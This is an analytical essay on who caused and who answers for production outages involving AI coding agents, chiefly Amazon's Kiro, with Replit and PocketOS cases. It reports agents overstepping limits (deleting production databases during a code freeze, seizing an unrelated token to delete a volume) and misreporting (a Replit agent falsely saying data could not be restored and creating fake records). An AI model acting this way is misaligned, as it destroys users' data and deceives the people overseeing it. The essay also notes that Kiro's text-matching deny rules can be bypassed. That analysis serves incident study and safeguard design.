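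If Kiro did choose the deletion, the conclusion follows even if an engineer working by hand would have done the same. The but-for test would not count Kiro as a cause in that case, but the test is known to fail when a second cause is waiting in reserve. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) gives the example of an assassin who poisons a victim's drink while a backup stands ready to do it if the assassin does not. The victim would have died anyway, yet the assassin caused the death and the backup did not. Likewise, an engineer who would have deleted the environment by hand did not cause the disruption if Kiro deleted it first.

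Amazon's reply also starts from a sound premise. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* compares three cases in which an agent deleted a production database despite its instructions. One happened in February 2026 at DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. An agent was moving the site's infrastructure when it ran Terraform's `destroy` command with an out-of-date record of what existed. This deleted the production database, which AWS hosted, and its automatic backups. The data was restored a day later from a copy that AWS's support staff held internally. In all three cases, the data survived because of something the agent could not reach.

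But the reply assumes that the tool chose badly, since limiting permissions prevents no harm if the choice is good. It is a good argument about what a company should fix, but it is compatible with everything the critics conclude and cannot support the claim "not AI error". It also implies that Amazon should not have let Kiro use an engineer's full permissions, even when those permissions were right for the engineer.

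The newsletter adds that Amazon cannot sell Kiro's autonomy as transformative and then call it incidental when something breaks. This is partly persuasive, though a carmaker can advertise a fast car and still tell drivers to wear seat belts. Amazon could resolve the inconsistency by saying that Kiro is useful, sometimes makes bad choices, and needs tight limits.

### Why joint causes resist division

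In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie explains how several things can each be a cause of one event. His example is a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit could not have caused the fire alone, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler in the right place. Together these conditions were enough, but without the short circuit the others would not have been. The short circuit was still not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one.

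Mackie calls a factor like this an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. For December, let R stand for the broad role, D for an action that deletes production, and N for the absence of anything to stop it. Y stands for every other way Cost Explorer could have failed, such as a power cut. Then:

Cost Explorer fails if and only if (R and D and N) or Y

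If Kiro deleted the environment, R, D and N were all present. On Mackie's account, to say that the role caused the disruption is usually to claim that the role was a condition of this kind, that it and the other parts of its group were present, and that nothing in Y had happened. The same is true of the deletion, so anyone who accepts for these reasons that the role was a cause must accept that the deletion was one too. Mackie notes that his analysis does not guarantee a single cause for each event, and that ordinary speech does not require one.

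The December disruption cannot be divided into, say, 70 percent permission error and 30 percent agent's error. Causes have definite shares when their effects add up, as when one tap puts 70 litres into a bath and another puts in 30. The disruption required both the role's permissions and the agent's deletion, so correcting either one would have prevented all of it. People can still divide the blame or the bill, but they need moral or legal reasons for the split.

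A permission error and an agent's choice error are separate in that either can happen without the other. When the harm would not have happened without both, investigators can identify both errors but cannot measure how much of the harm is due to each.

Mackie also explains how two people can look at the same facts and name different causes. Asking for a cause means comparing one case with a range of others, which he calls the causal field. If someone asks why a man developed skin cancer this year and not earlier, the answer may be that he was exposed to radiation. But radiation can't explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not.

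If Amazon compares the December incident with the times its engineers used Kiro safely, the faulty role is what differed, because Kiro was present every time. Critics can instead compare it with the times someone used an overly broad role without incident, and then what differed is the deletion. Both comparisons are legitimate. Amazon is wrong only to treat its answer as a denial of the critics' answer, because the two answers address different questions.

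### Which factor was abnormal

Hitchcock and Knobe argue that when several things were necessary for an event, people single out the abnormal one as its cause. In one of their experiments, participants read about a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, but one day both do. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average of 4.9 to the statement that the red wire caused the short circuit and 2.7 to the same statement about the black wire, although the two wires contributed equally in physical terms. The study had 3,422 participants, and the 327 philosophers among them showed the same pattern.

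The tendency to pick something abnormal as the cause cannot just be a search for someone to punish, because people show it even with a wire, which nobody blames, and when the result is good. Participants read about a patient who recovered after a doctor approved a drug against hospital policy and a pharmacist approved it properly. They were more willing to say that the doctor's decision caused the recovery than that the pharmacist's did. Hitchcock and Knobe think the tendency is useful, because correcting whatever was abnormal is usually the best way to change what happens next time.

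The dispute over the December incident is largely about which factor was abnormal. Amazon says it was the access role, which it calls "misconfigured" and "broader than expected", and treats the engineer's use of Kiro as ordinary. Critics see broad permissions as a common failing and the deletion of a live environment as the abnormal event.

Hitchcock and Knobe's kinds of norm lead to different answers. If the norm is what usually happens, the critics probably have the better case, because few organisations keep permissions narrow and agents rarely destroy a production environment. Amazon has the better case on the public evidence if the norm is the company's rules, because it says the role was misconfigured and nobody has shown that Kiro broke any rule that applied to it.

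A machine can also be abnormal by failing to work as it should, and Amazon's critics disagree about whether Kiro failed in this way. Tech Between the Lines maintains that Kiro behaved "exactly as designed" with imperfect guardrails around it, which makes the deletion sound rather normal. But an agent can follow its design and still do its job badly. A coding agent is supposed to repair faults without taking the service down, and by that standard the deletion was abnormal even if nothing inside Kiro had malfunctioned.

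Which cause to name also depends on the purpose of naming it. Someone trying to prevent a repeat at AWS can sensibly name the access role, because an administrator can correct it in minutes, whereas no single edit to a language model would guarantee that it never deletes the wrong thing. A customer deciding whether to let Kiro work on a live system has no control over Amazon's internal roles and needs to know how Kiro chooses its actions.

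### A borrowed key, a script and a car

Suppose a company mistakenly gives a new employee an administrator's key instead of the key to a supply cupboard. A manager asks the employee to do something about a noisy fan. The employee opens the server room and switches off every machine in it, which takes down the company's website. Whoever handed over the key made a permission error. The employee also made a choice error by switching off the machines, and hardly anyone would deny that just because the key gave them access.

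People would blame a new employee less for switching off the machines, but that action would still be a cause. The example does support Amazon's view of the remedy, because the company would be wise to take back the key before trying to improve the employee's judgement.

Amazon's defence would be stronger if the tool were a fixed script. Suppose an engineer has a script that deletes and rebuilds a test environment every night, and one evening runs it while logged in to production. The script's author set every step in advance and the script makes no choices as it runs, so the choice error is the engineer's. If the engineer's role should not have had access to production, there is also a permission error. "User error, not tool error" would be a fair description, unless the script's author should have made it check which environment it was running in.

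Whether Kiro resembled the employee or the script depends largely on the engineer's prompt, which nobody has published. If the engineer asked Kiro to rebuild the environment but was in the wrong one, Kiro did much the same job as the script. If the engineer asked for a bug fix and Kiro chose to rebuild the environment, it resembled the employee, and the comparison to "any developer tool" is a poor one.

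Schuman's *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* separates the errors differently, using the analogy of a self-driving car that breaks through a guardrail on a bend before the driver can react. Schuman concedes that one could blame the driver for trusting the car in the first place.

In a car crash, the closest equivalent to an access control is the guardrail. Engineers put guardrails on bends because drivers sometimes leave the road, so a rail that gives way is a real defect, and replacing it may be the quickest way to save lives. But an investigator who blamed only the rail would leave out the steering that took the car off the road. flyingpenguin makes a similar point when it compares calling the agent's action "user error" to calling a car crash "road error".

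The comparison is unfair to Amazon in one respect, because how bad an agent's wrong choice looks depends partly on what its maker promised. A carmaker that sells a self-driving system invites people to trust its steering, while Amazon can say it told users to limit and supervise Kiro.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people build software by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the agent deleted the production database. According to *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), the deleted records covered about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, and the agent also created about 4,000 fake user records, apparently in the same incident.

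The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data with a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state. Fortune (2025) reported that this was false and that Lemkin recovered the data. The false statement was arguably another choice error, and it could have done as much harm as the first if Lemkin had believed it.

SFist (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes first. According to Tom's Hardware, it also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". These remarks are weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation that may have little to do with how it produced the command. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* recommends relying on logs, the state of the database and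 backup records when an agent has fabricated data or misreported what users can recover.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not blame the user. He wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", called this unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

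All three errors were present. The permission error was that an agent doing development work could reach production. The choice error was that it deleted data during a freeze. The oversight error was that the freeze was only an instruction, with no check to stop a destructive command. Masad's main remedy dealt with permissions, as Amazon's reply would recommend, but he didn't use the permission error to deny that the agent had done wrong.

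Replit may have found this harder to deny than Amazon did. It supplied both the agent and the platform that let the agent reach production, and Lemkin had explicitly told the agent not to make changes. Amazon also supplied both in December, but its own employee was using the agent, and the instructions remain private.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking-management software for car-rental companies. In the incident already mentioned, on 24 April 2026, its coding agent, the AI code editor Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, as did Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

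The accounts agree on the main facts. After its credentials failed in the staging environment, which is a test copy of the system, the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to send a request to delete a storage volume. Railway's API accepted the request immediately, with no confirmation step. Crane says that someone at PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that the team did not know it could delete anything else.

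Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the permission error. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right. A token limited to one environment would have protected the others, but none of the ordinary token types Abdelwahab lists is limited to one operation, such as managing domains. If the domains belonged to the production site, a token limited to production might still have allowed the deletion of the production volume.

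The agent's choice error is clearer here than in the other cases. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent looked outside its task for a credential that would let it delete. In the explanation Crane later obtained, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation needs the same caution as the Replit agent's, but Abdelwahab, whose company had its own reasons to blame the agent, also writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step".

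Crane says the agent broke explicit safety rules. But the rule the agent quoted forbids destructive *git* commands, which concern the history of a project's code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover it, though its spirit plainly did, as a sensible engineer would have understood. Crane concludes that a rule in an agent's instructions is "advisory, not enforcing".

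The incident also involved an oversight error, because the deletion went ahead without human approval or a confirmation step. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

The severity of the damage depended on the backups, which fall outside these three kinds of error. With the same permissions, choice and lack of checks, the loss could have been trivial or permanent. Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups with the volume, so the request deleted them too, and PocketOS had to restart from a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of their bookings. Tom's Hardware reported that the missing data was recovered, and Railway confirmed the recovery to Crane by 27 April.

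Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article. Railway's chief executive told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", much as Masad had said of the Replit deletion. Abdelwahab's post goes further than either in combining the two sides of the Kiro dispute. Abdelwahab attributes the decision to the agent, the excess access to the token, and the immediate loss to Railway's API, without treating any of these as a reason to deny the others.

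### How incident databases classify the Kiro event

Two public databases have classified the December event, and both attribute it to AI. The AI Incident Database, which uses a taxonomy from MIT, lists AI as the entity that "is presented as the main cause of the risk". It labels the event unintentional and post-deployment, meaning that it happened while the system was in use, and files it under "lack of capability or robustness".

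A program assigned these labels based on how the event "is presented", which depends heavily on press coverage. Of the five reports attached to the entry, one is Amazon's statement, and most of the others mention AI in their headlines. The entry also lists Cost Explorer, a tool for viewing bills, among the AI systems implicated, though the entry's written description is more careful. So the label "AI" is reasonable evidence of how the press described the event, but adds nothing to what is known about the cause.

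The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. Its entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* classifies the event as an AI incident on the grounds that an AI system's "malfunction" directly harmed the operation of critical infrastructure. That explanation is labelled as AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view.

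Some of that explanation goes beyond the evidence. It describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", but the Financial Times's sources said engineers had allowed them, and Amazon says the role's permissions were too broad. It also calls the event a malfunction, though nobody outside Amazon knows whether Kiro worked as designed. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), from the same monitor, explains a similar event differently, saying that the agent's "autonomous decision" caused direct harm. That wording would suit the Kiro event better if the newspaper's sources are right.

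An incident record that allows only one main cause forces the analyst to make a choice that the facts may not support. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes recording several factors together. System factors are developers' decisions about how to build an agent. Contextual factors include the tools the agent can use. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent understands a situation or decides what to do. They come closest in time to the harm, but they arise from the system and its context. Under this scheme, an analyst would record Kiro's broad permissions as a contextual factor and the decision to delete, if Kiro made it, as a cognitive error. The analyst could record the permissions from Amazon's statement, but would need Kiro's logs and the engineer's prompt to record the decision.

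## What Amazon changed afterwards and what the changes imply

Amazon has not released the records that would show who chose to delete the environment. But it has changed its rules and its product since December, and these changes are indirect evidence of what it thinks went wrong. The changes it announced go beyond narrowing the faulty role, which is the fix that would have matched its explanation.

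### Remedies as evidence

A company may add a safeguard without believing that the lack of one caused the incident. A shop that installs brighter lights after a customer trips may have wanted them for years. US federal courts do not accept later repairs as proof of negligence, partly for this reason and partly so that companies don't delay repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. In its February statement, Amazon gave an innocent motive for its changes: "we insist on learning from our operational experience".

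The weight of a safeguard as evidence depends on how much more likely Amazon was to adopt it if Kiro had chosen badly than if Kiro had not. With B for a bad choice by Kiro and S for the safeguard:

odds of B after learning of S = odds of B before × P(S | B) ÷ P(S | not B)

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone initially thinks Kiro is as likely as not to have made a bad choice, and that Amazon would have introduced peer review with a probability of 90 percent after a bad choice and 60 percent otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the introduction of peer review raises the probability of a bad choice only from 50 to 60 percent. A ban on agents deleting anything in production would be much stronger evidence of a bad choice, because a company that blamed only an access role would have little reason to impose one. Amazon has not announced such a ban.

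### The safeguards after December

Amazon's February statement mentions "numerous safeguards" but names only one, mandatory peer review for production access. The Financial Times had reported that Amazon also introduced staff training, which Amazon has not described. Amazon presumably corrected the role too, but the statement does not mention this.

These measures would work against different errors:

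| Measure | Permission error | Choice error | Oversight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the role | Corrects it | Limits the damage but leaves the choice as bad as before | No effect |
| Peer review of access | A colleague may notice that the role is too broad | Little effect once the engineer has access | Adds a check before access |
| Peer review of each change | Leaves the role too broad | A colleague may stop a bad change by a person or an agent | Adds a check before the change |
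| Staff training | Engineers may check what a role allows | May improve people's choices, but not the agent's | Engineers may read an agent's proposals more carefully |

The table has two rows for peer review because Amazon's phrase "peer review for production access" is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means that a colleague approves an engineer's request to access production. The colleague might ask why the role can delete things, but after approval, an agent using the engineer's credentials could still choose a disastrous repair. If Amazon meant that a colleague must approve each change, the review would also catch that repair, whether Kiro or the engineer proposed it.

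The literal reading fits Amazon's explanation, since having a second person check access is a natural remedy for badly configured access. The broader reading fits the account of the newspaper's sources, who said that nobody had to approve the engineers' changes. On either reading, Amazon closed a gap that it had not listed among the causes. This is fair evidence that it saw a failure of oversight in December as well as a faulty role. It is only slight evidence about Kiro, because a careful company would also want a second approver to catch people's mistakes.

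The training is even harder to interpret. A course on checking a role's permissions would fit the spokesperson's remark that the engineer was confused about their privileges, while a course on supervising agents would suggest Amazon thought someone had supervised Kiro badly.

Peer review also works only if reviewers pay attention, which is much harder for a company to enforce than the requirement to get approval. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer as saying that people had come to rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's impression, and it concerns code, not access to production.

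### The retail outages of March 2026

On 2 March 2026, customers on Amazon's shopping site saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The incident reportedly produced about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders (The Safety Mag, *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*). Three days later, the website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not pay, look up their accounts or see prices. The outage tracker Downdetector received more than 22,000 reports (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports four high-severity incidents in a single week.

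Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the technology behind the shopping site, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times obtained his email and the briefing note for the meeting, which linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note also mentioned a "high blast radius", meaning that a single failure caused widespread damage. Its list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI for which good practices and safeguards were "not yet fully established".

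Two Fortune articles credit different outlets with discovering that someone removed the note's reference to AI before the meeting. Roytburg writes that the Financial Times had seen both versions of the document, while Nolan credits CNBC with reporting the deletion and says both outlets had seen the original wording. It is therefore unclear whether both outlets discovered the deletion independently or one of the articles credits the wrong outlet.

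The deletion doesn't show that the reference was true. An editor may have removed it because it was embarrassing and likely to leak, or because somebody had checked the incidents and found that AI had little to do with them. The original wording is better evidence, because whoever wrote it was describing the company's problems to colleagues and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the role of tools that Amazon was urging everyone to use. But the note concerned the retail business, and the reported parts don't mention Kiro or Cost Explorer.

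### What Amazon denied

Amazon replied with its second post correcting the Financial Times. It conceded that one incident involved AI tools but said none involved AI-written code. It also said the incidents were unrelated to one another and had not involved AWS.

The post and the briefing note could both be accurate because they cover different periods. Amazon's post is about a few outages "over the course of a week", while the note described a trend over months, which Roytburg says went back to the third quarter of the year. Readers can infer little from one incident in a week about how many there were in the preceding half-year, and Amazon gave no figure for the longer period.

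The two documents also use different categories. A change is "AI-assisted" if an engineer makes it on an AI tool's advice, even if the engineer types every line. Amazon's denial that AI-written code was involved therefore does little to rebut the note's claim about AI-assisted changes. In the one incident that Amazon concedes, an engineer followed a tool's bad advice, which makes the change AI-assisted but not AI-written.

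### What the newspaper corrected

According to Amazon, other outlets repeated the false claims "even after the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions". Amazon did not list the corrections, but copies of the article differ in the sentence about approval by senior engineers. In one version, junior and mid-level engineers "will now require" more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes. A copy posted to a mailing list has "require" instead, and adds that Treadwell said this in the briefing note.

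The version with "will now" is probably the earlier one, because The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which summarised the newspaper's report, also says engineers "now" need the sign-off. If so, the newspaper withdrew its claim that the rule was new and clarified which document the claim came from. It did not withdraw the claim that Treadwell had written about senior sign-off, and the mailing-list copy still has "AI-related outages" in its headline. The newspaper may have made other corrections that are not visible in these copies.

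Amazon's post calls false the claim that the company "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools". That denial would be compatible with an older rule. But Rogelberg reports a broader denial, in which the company said that junior and mid-level engineers are not required to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes at all. This contradicts even the softer wording of the newspaper's account of the briefing note. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or the note may have described one team's practice.

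Later commentary often overlooked the dispute about the additional senior reviews. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, reports them as fact and bases part of its advice to companies on them.

The Indian broadcaster NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that Amazon also introduced a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of the systems most important to shoppers. Engineers had to get two reviews and document a change before deploying it. The Safety Mag adds that changes had to pass automated reliability checks. According to Roytburg, CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell called the approach "controlled friction".

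These rules appear to cover all changes to the critical systems, whether a person or an AI wrote them. If so, Amazon's denial can be literally true, because the rules are not specific to "engineers working with AI tools", even though they slow those engineers down too. Like the peer review in December, the reset is weak evidence about AI, because a company would want two reviewers whether it was worried about its agents or about tired engineers.

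### The two rebuttals compared

Amazon used the phrase "user error" in both posts, but the events were different in kind.

| | December disruption | March incident involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI tool did | Reportedly deleted and recreated an environment | Gave an engineer inaccurate advice |
| Who acted on the live system | Kiro, according to the newspaper's sources | An engineer |
| Amazon's explanation | User error in the form of misconfigured access controls | User error that Amazon's systems allowed to spread |
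| Amazon on the part played by AI | "Not AI" | "Unrelated to AI" |
| Remedy Amazon named | Peer review for production access, among other safeguards | Updated internal guidance |

In March, an engineer acted on advice that the tool had inferred from the outdated wiki page. The engineer could have checked the advice, so "user error" is a reasonable name for that last step.

The claim "unrelated to AI" is much harder to defend, because Amazon's own account includes a mistake by an AI tool. The best defence is that an engineer who read the old page directly would have made the same mistake. That would be convincing if the tool had only repeated the page, but Amazon wrote that the tool "inferred" the advice, which suggests that the page did not state it. An engineer might also have noticed the page's date or an obsolete name, which a tool's answer can leave out.

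Amazon's post now refers to "an AI tool", but Roytburg quoted it as "an agent" on 12 March, and Wharton gives the phrase as "an AI agent". Amazon may have edited the post, or Wharton may have picked up a misquotation from Fortune. The difference is small, since the tool doesn't make the change itself in either version.

If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro wrongly judged in December that deletion was the best repair, then carried it out on the live system without a person intervening. Blaming a user is therefore harder to justify for December than for March, unless an engineer approved a clear proposal. Yet Amazon gave AI a smaller role in its account of the December event than in its account of the March one.

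In the posts, Amazon's "user error" meant a mistake with permissions in December and trusting bad advice in March. Someone always gives an agent its permissions, and someone always sets it to work or acts on its output, so a company could call nearly any failure of this sort user error. It could do so even when the AI had also made a serious mistake, as it had in March by Amazon's own account.

Amazon is more candid in the March post in one respect, because it separates the user's mistake from the failure to contain it. To describe the December incident the same way, Amazon would have had to name the mistake that its access controls failed to contain.

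### A production agent with read-only access

By August 2026, one of Kiro's own teams was letting an agent investigate faults in production. According to Somarouthu, when an alarm goes off, monitoring software opens a ticket and a program starts a separate Kiro session for that ticket. The agent searches logs and past investigations, rules out explanations one by one, and posts a diagnosis with links to the queries behind each claim. An engineer reads the diagnosis and decides what to do next.

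The agent's access to AWS accounts is read-only. It can look up the state of a database or a server, but AWS would reject any attempt to delete one with those credentials. Kiro was reportedly also responding to a fault in December, but under a role that allowed deletion. If it had made the same bad choice with the August team's credentials, AWS would have returned an error instead of deleting anything.

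Although 96.9 percent of the agent's tool calls are reads, one deletion among the rest could take down a service, so the read-only role is a better protection than the high share of reads. Somarouthu writes that the team can require approval for the other calls. The agent is also connected to tickets, chat, code review and deployment pipelines, so it may still be able to cause changes even with read-only access to AWS accounts.

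The system stores engineers' corrections and supplies them to the agent in later sessions. Engineers also review the instructions the agent drafts for itself after an unfamiliar incident. Somarouthu admits that this process has failed before, when the component that collects lessons accepted text it should not have.

None of this is an admission about December. Somarouthu does not mention the disruption, the team runs Kiro's own servers and not Cost Explorer, and read-only access is an obvious choice for an agent whose job is diagnosis. But the design depends on a distinction between finding out what is wrong, which the engineers trust the agent to do, and deciding what to do about it, which they keep for themselves. The February statement avoids this distinction, which would be an odd one to make if only the permissions mattered.

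By December 2026, the pressure on engineers' attention had grown. In *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026), Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, says that one engineer on the team might have as many as 50 agents running at once. Kam wants each to run "with as little interruption as possible". Nobody can carefully read approval prompts from 50 agents, so the limits on what each agent may do become more important.

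Kam also uses an old Amazon distinction between "two-way doors", decisions that are easy to reverse, and "one-way doors", which are hard to undo and deserve more scrutiny. Kam applied it to the design of Kiro's features, such as its memory, and not to individual commands. It would also suit commands well, since they range from restarting a server, usually a two-way door, to deleting a production database without a backup, a one-way door.

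### Later changes to Kiro's permissions

AWS has also rebuilt the system that controls what Kiro may do without the user's approval. Version 1.0 of the development environment replaced the lists of trusted and denied commands in use in December 2025. Unless a user adds rules, the new version runs read-only Git commands automatically and asks for approval before most other shell commands, according to Kiro's *Agent Focus, Permissions, Custom Agents, and More*.

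The most relevant change is to the denylist. In December, a match on the denylist only made Kiro ask, so an engineer in a hurry could still approve the command. AWS now tells users to turn those entries into "deny" rules, which block the command outright. For the invented stacks used earlier, a team could write:

```yaml
rules:
  - capability: shell
    match: ["aws cloudformation delete-stack*"]
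    effect: deny
```

Kiro's documentation, as of 18 November 2026, gives four effects in order of strength:

deny > ask > allow > evaluate

If several rules match a command, Kiro applies the strictest, regardless of where it is set, so a deny rule still applies when a user has told Kiro to trust every tool. Kiro cannot edit its own permission files, and an agent it starts to help with a task cannot gain broader permissions than the session that started it.

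The rule above compares text, so it would not match a script that deletes the stack, or the same command with an option such as `--region` placed directly after `aws`. Kiro would normally ask before running either, unless the user had trusted everything. An engineer with no deny rules, a trust-all setting and an overly broad AWS role could still lose a production environment in the way the newspaper described.

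Administrators can now block shell commands, or require approval for them, across a whole organisation. They do this through Enterprise Management, which Kiro's *Changelog* describes as a preview for new customer profiles in one US region. This control would have addressed one of the possible failures in December, an engineer's own overly permissive settings. Amazon has not said whether its engineers work under such a policy.

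The command-line version now also warns users when they start it with administrator privileges on their own computer, according to Kiro's *Changelog*. A warning like this could have helped the December engineer, who believed their privileges were narrower than they were. But it covers the local machine, not AWS roles, and it does not stop the session.

Not every change gives people more control. In a newer mode, "Approve for me", a model judges actions that no rule covers. It approves those it classifies as safe, blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and refers uncertain cases to the user. This may well be safer than a person clicking through dozens of prompts. But to judge a `delete-stack` command correctly, the model would need to determine whether the stack was live, which the engineer in Quinn's reconstruction got wrong. Amazon warns in Kiro's documentation that the mode does not replace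 other security controls. The browser version of Kiro approves all actions by default and runs them in an isolated cloud sandbox.

AWS has not linked any of these changes to the December disruption, and customer demand or competition could explain all of them, so they are poor evidence of what happened to Cost Explorer. They do show that AWS designs for agents that make bad choices, since a model that blocks unsafe actions is useful only if Kiro sometimes proposes them.

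The same assumption underlies AWS Greenlight, which AWS released in preview on 1 December 2026. Customers write rules for their agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will follow them, as Wheatley (2026) explains in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*. This approach supports Amazon's best argument about December, that companies should rely on limits and not on an agent's judgement. But the proof only shows that an agent will follow the rules, so it would not prevent an agent from deleting a production environment if the rules allowed it.

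## Who answers for what the agent did

Finding the cause of a disruption does not settle who should answer for it. When a worn brake causes a car crash, people still ask who sold the brake, who should have replaced it and who decided to drive. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* presents the Kiro dispute as an example of the wider question of who or what is responsible when an agent goes wrong. Even if an agent caused the disruption, only a person or company can apologise, pay compensation or change the rules.

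Amazon called the interruption "the result of user error", which is a claim about its cause as well as about blame. On its own, "not AI error" could mean only that a machine cannot bear blame, which hardly anyone would dispute.

### The candidates

People usually hold someone responsible to the extent that they could have prevented the harm and had reason to foresee it. At least four candidates for responsibility had some control over what happened in December.

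| Candidate | What they controlled | What they had reason to know | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Which role to use, what to ask of Kiro and how closely to watch it | That an agent can run destructive commands | Whether they approved a deletion |
| Whoever defined the role | What AWS would let the role do | That engineers' tools work with engineers' permissions | Whether this was the same engineer, and why the role was so broad |
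| Managers | Targets for using AI, and the rules on second approval | That some staff doubted the tools | Whether pressure to use AI affected this job |
| Kiro's developers | Its default settings, its prompts and how readily it proposes drastic repairs | That users sometimes trust too many commands | Whether Kiro worked as they intended |

The engineer was closest to the event but had less reason to expect the harm, because they had misjudged what the role allowed. If the senior AWS employee was right that the outages were "entirely foreseeable", this counts mostly against the people who set the rules, because an engineer cannot make peer review mandatory across a company.

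When PocketOS lost its database, the customer, the maker of the coding tool and the hosting provider were separate companies, and each had a reason to point out the others' mistakes. In the December incident, Amazon employed the engineer, operated Cost Explorer and sold Kiro. Nobody outside the company had both access to the logs and an interest in disputing its account of what happened.

By calling the incident "user error", Amazon therefore blamed its own staff and cleared a product it sells. This was no excuse to the customers who lost access to Cost Explorer, since a company is as responsible to its customers for its employees' mistakes as for its tools'. The defence was more useful to Amazon as a message to potential Kiro buyers, who would themselves be the "users".

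### The critics' case

Corey Quinn's column in The Register was titled "Amazon would rather blame its own engineers than its AI", according to LowEndBox. In March, Quinn repeated the charge, writing that the company was spending "more energy defending AI's reputation than defending its engineers'". He argues that Amazon laid off thousands of people, pressed the remaining teams to use AI tools, and then, when something broke, blamed people for failing to supervise the AI. Meanwhile, Quinn writes, its chief executive told staff that AI would help AWS reach $600 billion in annual revenue by 2036, up from $128.7 billion in 2025.

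Michał Woźniak, another critic, accuses Amazon of crediting AI when that is useful and calling AI's involvement a coincidence when it isn't useful. A company can believe without contradiction that a tool saves time on average and that it played no part in a particular failure. But a company that believes the first has a reason to want the second to be true, so outsiders should expect evidence that the tool played no part.

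There is fairly good evidence that Amazon employees were under pressure to use AI. Employees told the Financial Times that the company had set an 80 percent target for weekly AI use and was closely tracking adoption. Some doubted that the tools were useful for most of their work, given the risk of error. These doubts were about AI tools in general, but Gizmodo adds that engineers were unhappy at being steered to Kiro when they would have preferred rivals such as Claude Code. flyingpenguin describes the 80 percent target as one for Kiro alone, which is stricter than what the Financial Times reported. Amazon says it does not require teams to use AI tools, and it told the newspaper it wanted employees and customers to benefit from greater efficiency.

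None of this shows that the target contributed to the December disruption. An engineer could meet it by asking an AI tool for help with a test once a week, without giving an agent access to a live system. The target matters more for deciding who is responsible, because managers who press staff to use a tool, and count how many do, share the duty to make its use safe with the people who follow their advice.

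The layoffs are further removed from the event. Quinn argues that peer review requires the people Amazon has been laying off. He describes the remedy as review of AI-generated changes, while Amazon announced review for production access, but both take a colleague's time. No source links the layoffs to the lack of a second approver in December.

LowEndBox suggests that Amazon may have blamed a person because everyone accepts that people make mistakes, whereas admitting that its AI failed would damage a product it has promoted as exceptionally capable. This is plausible, but Amazon has also blamed people when it had no AI to protect. CloudCheckr's *AWS Outage Takeaways* (2017) quotes Amazon's explanation of an outage of S3, the AWS storage service. According to Amazon, an authorised employee following an established procedure ran a command to remove a few servers, but entered one of the inputs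 incorrectly and removed too many.

Amazon had used this kind of explanation before Kiro. In 2017, however, it described the command, what the employee meant to do and what the mistake was. In February 2026 it named the faulty permissions but not the action that used them. The comparison weakens Quinn's charge about blaming engineers but strengthens the complaint that Amazon did not say what Kiro did.

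### The case for naming a person

The law firm Baker Botts quotes a 1979 IBM training manual that begins, "A computer can never be held accountable". Nobody can discipline Kiro, sue it or expect it to feel ashamed. A company that says only "the AI did it" identifies a cause but no person to question.

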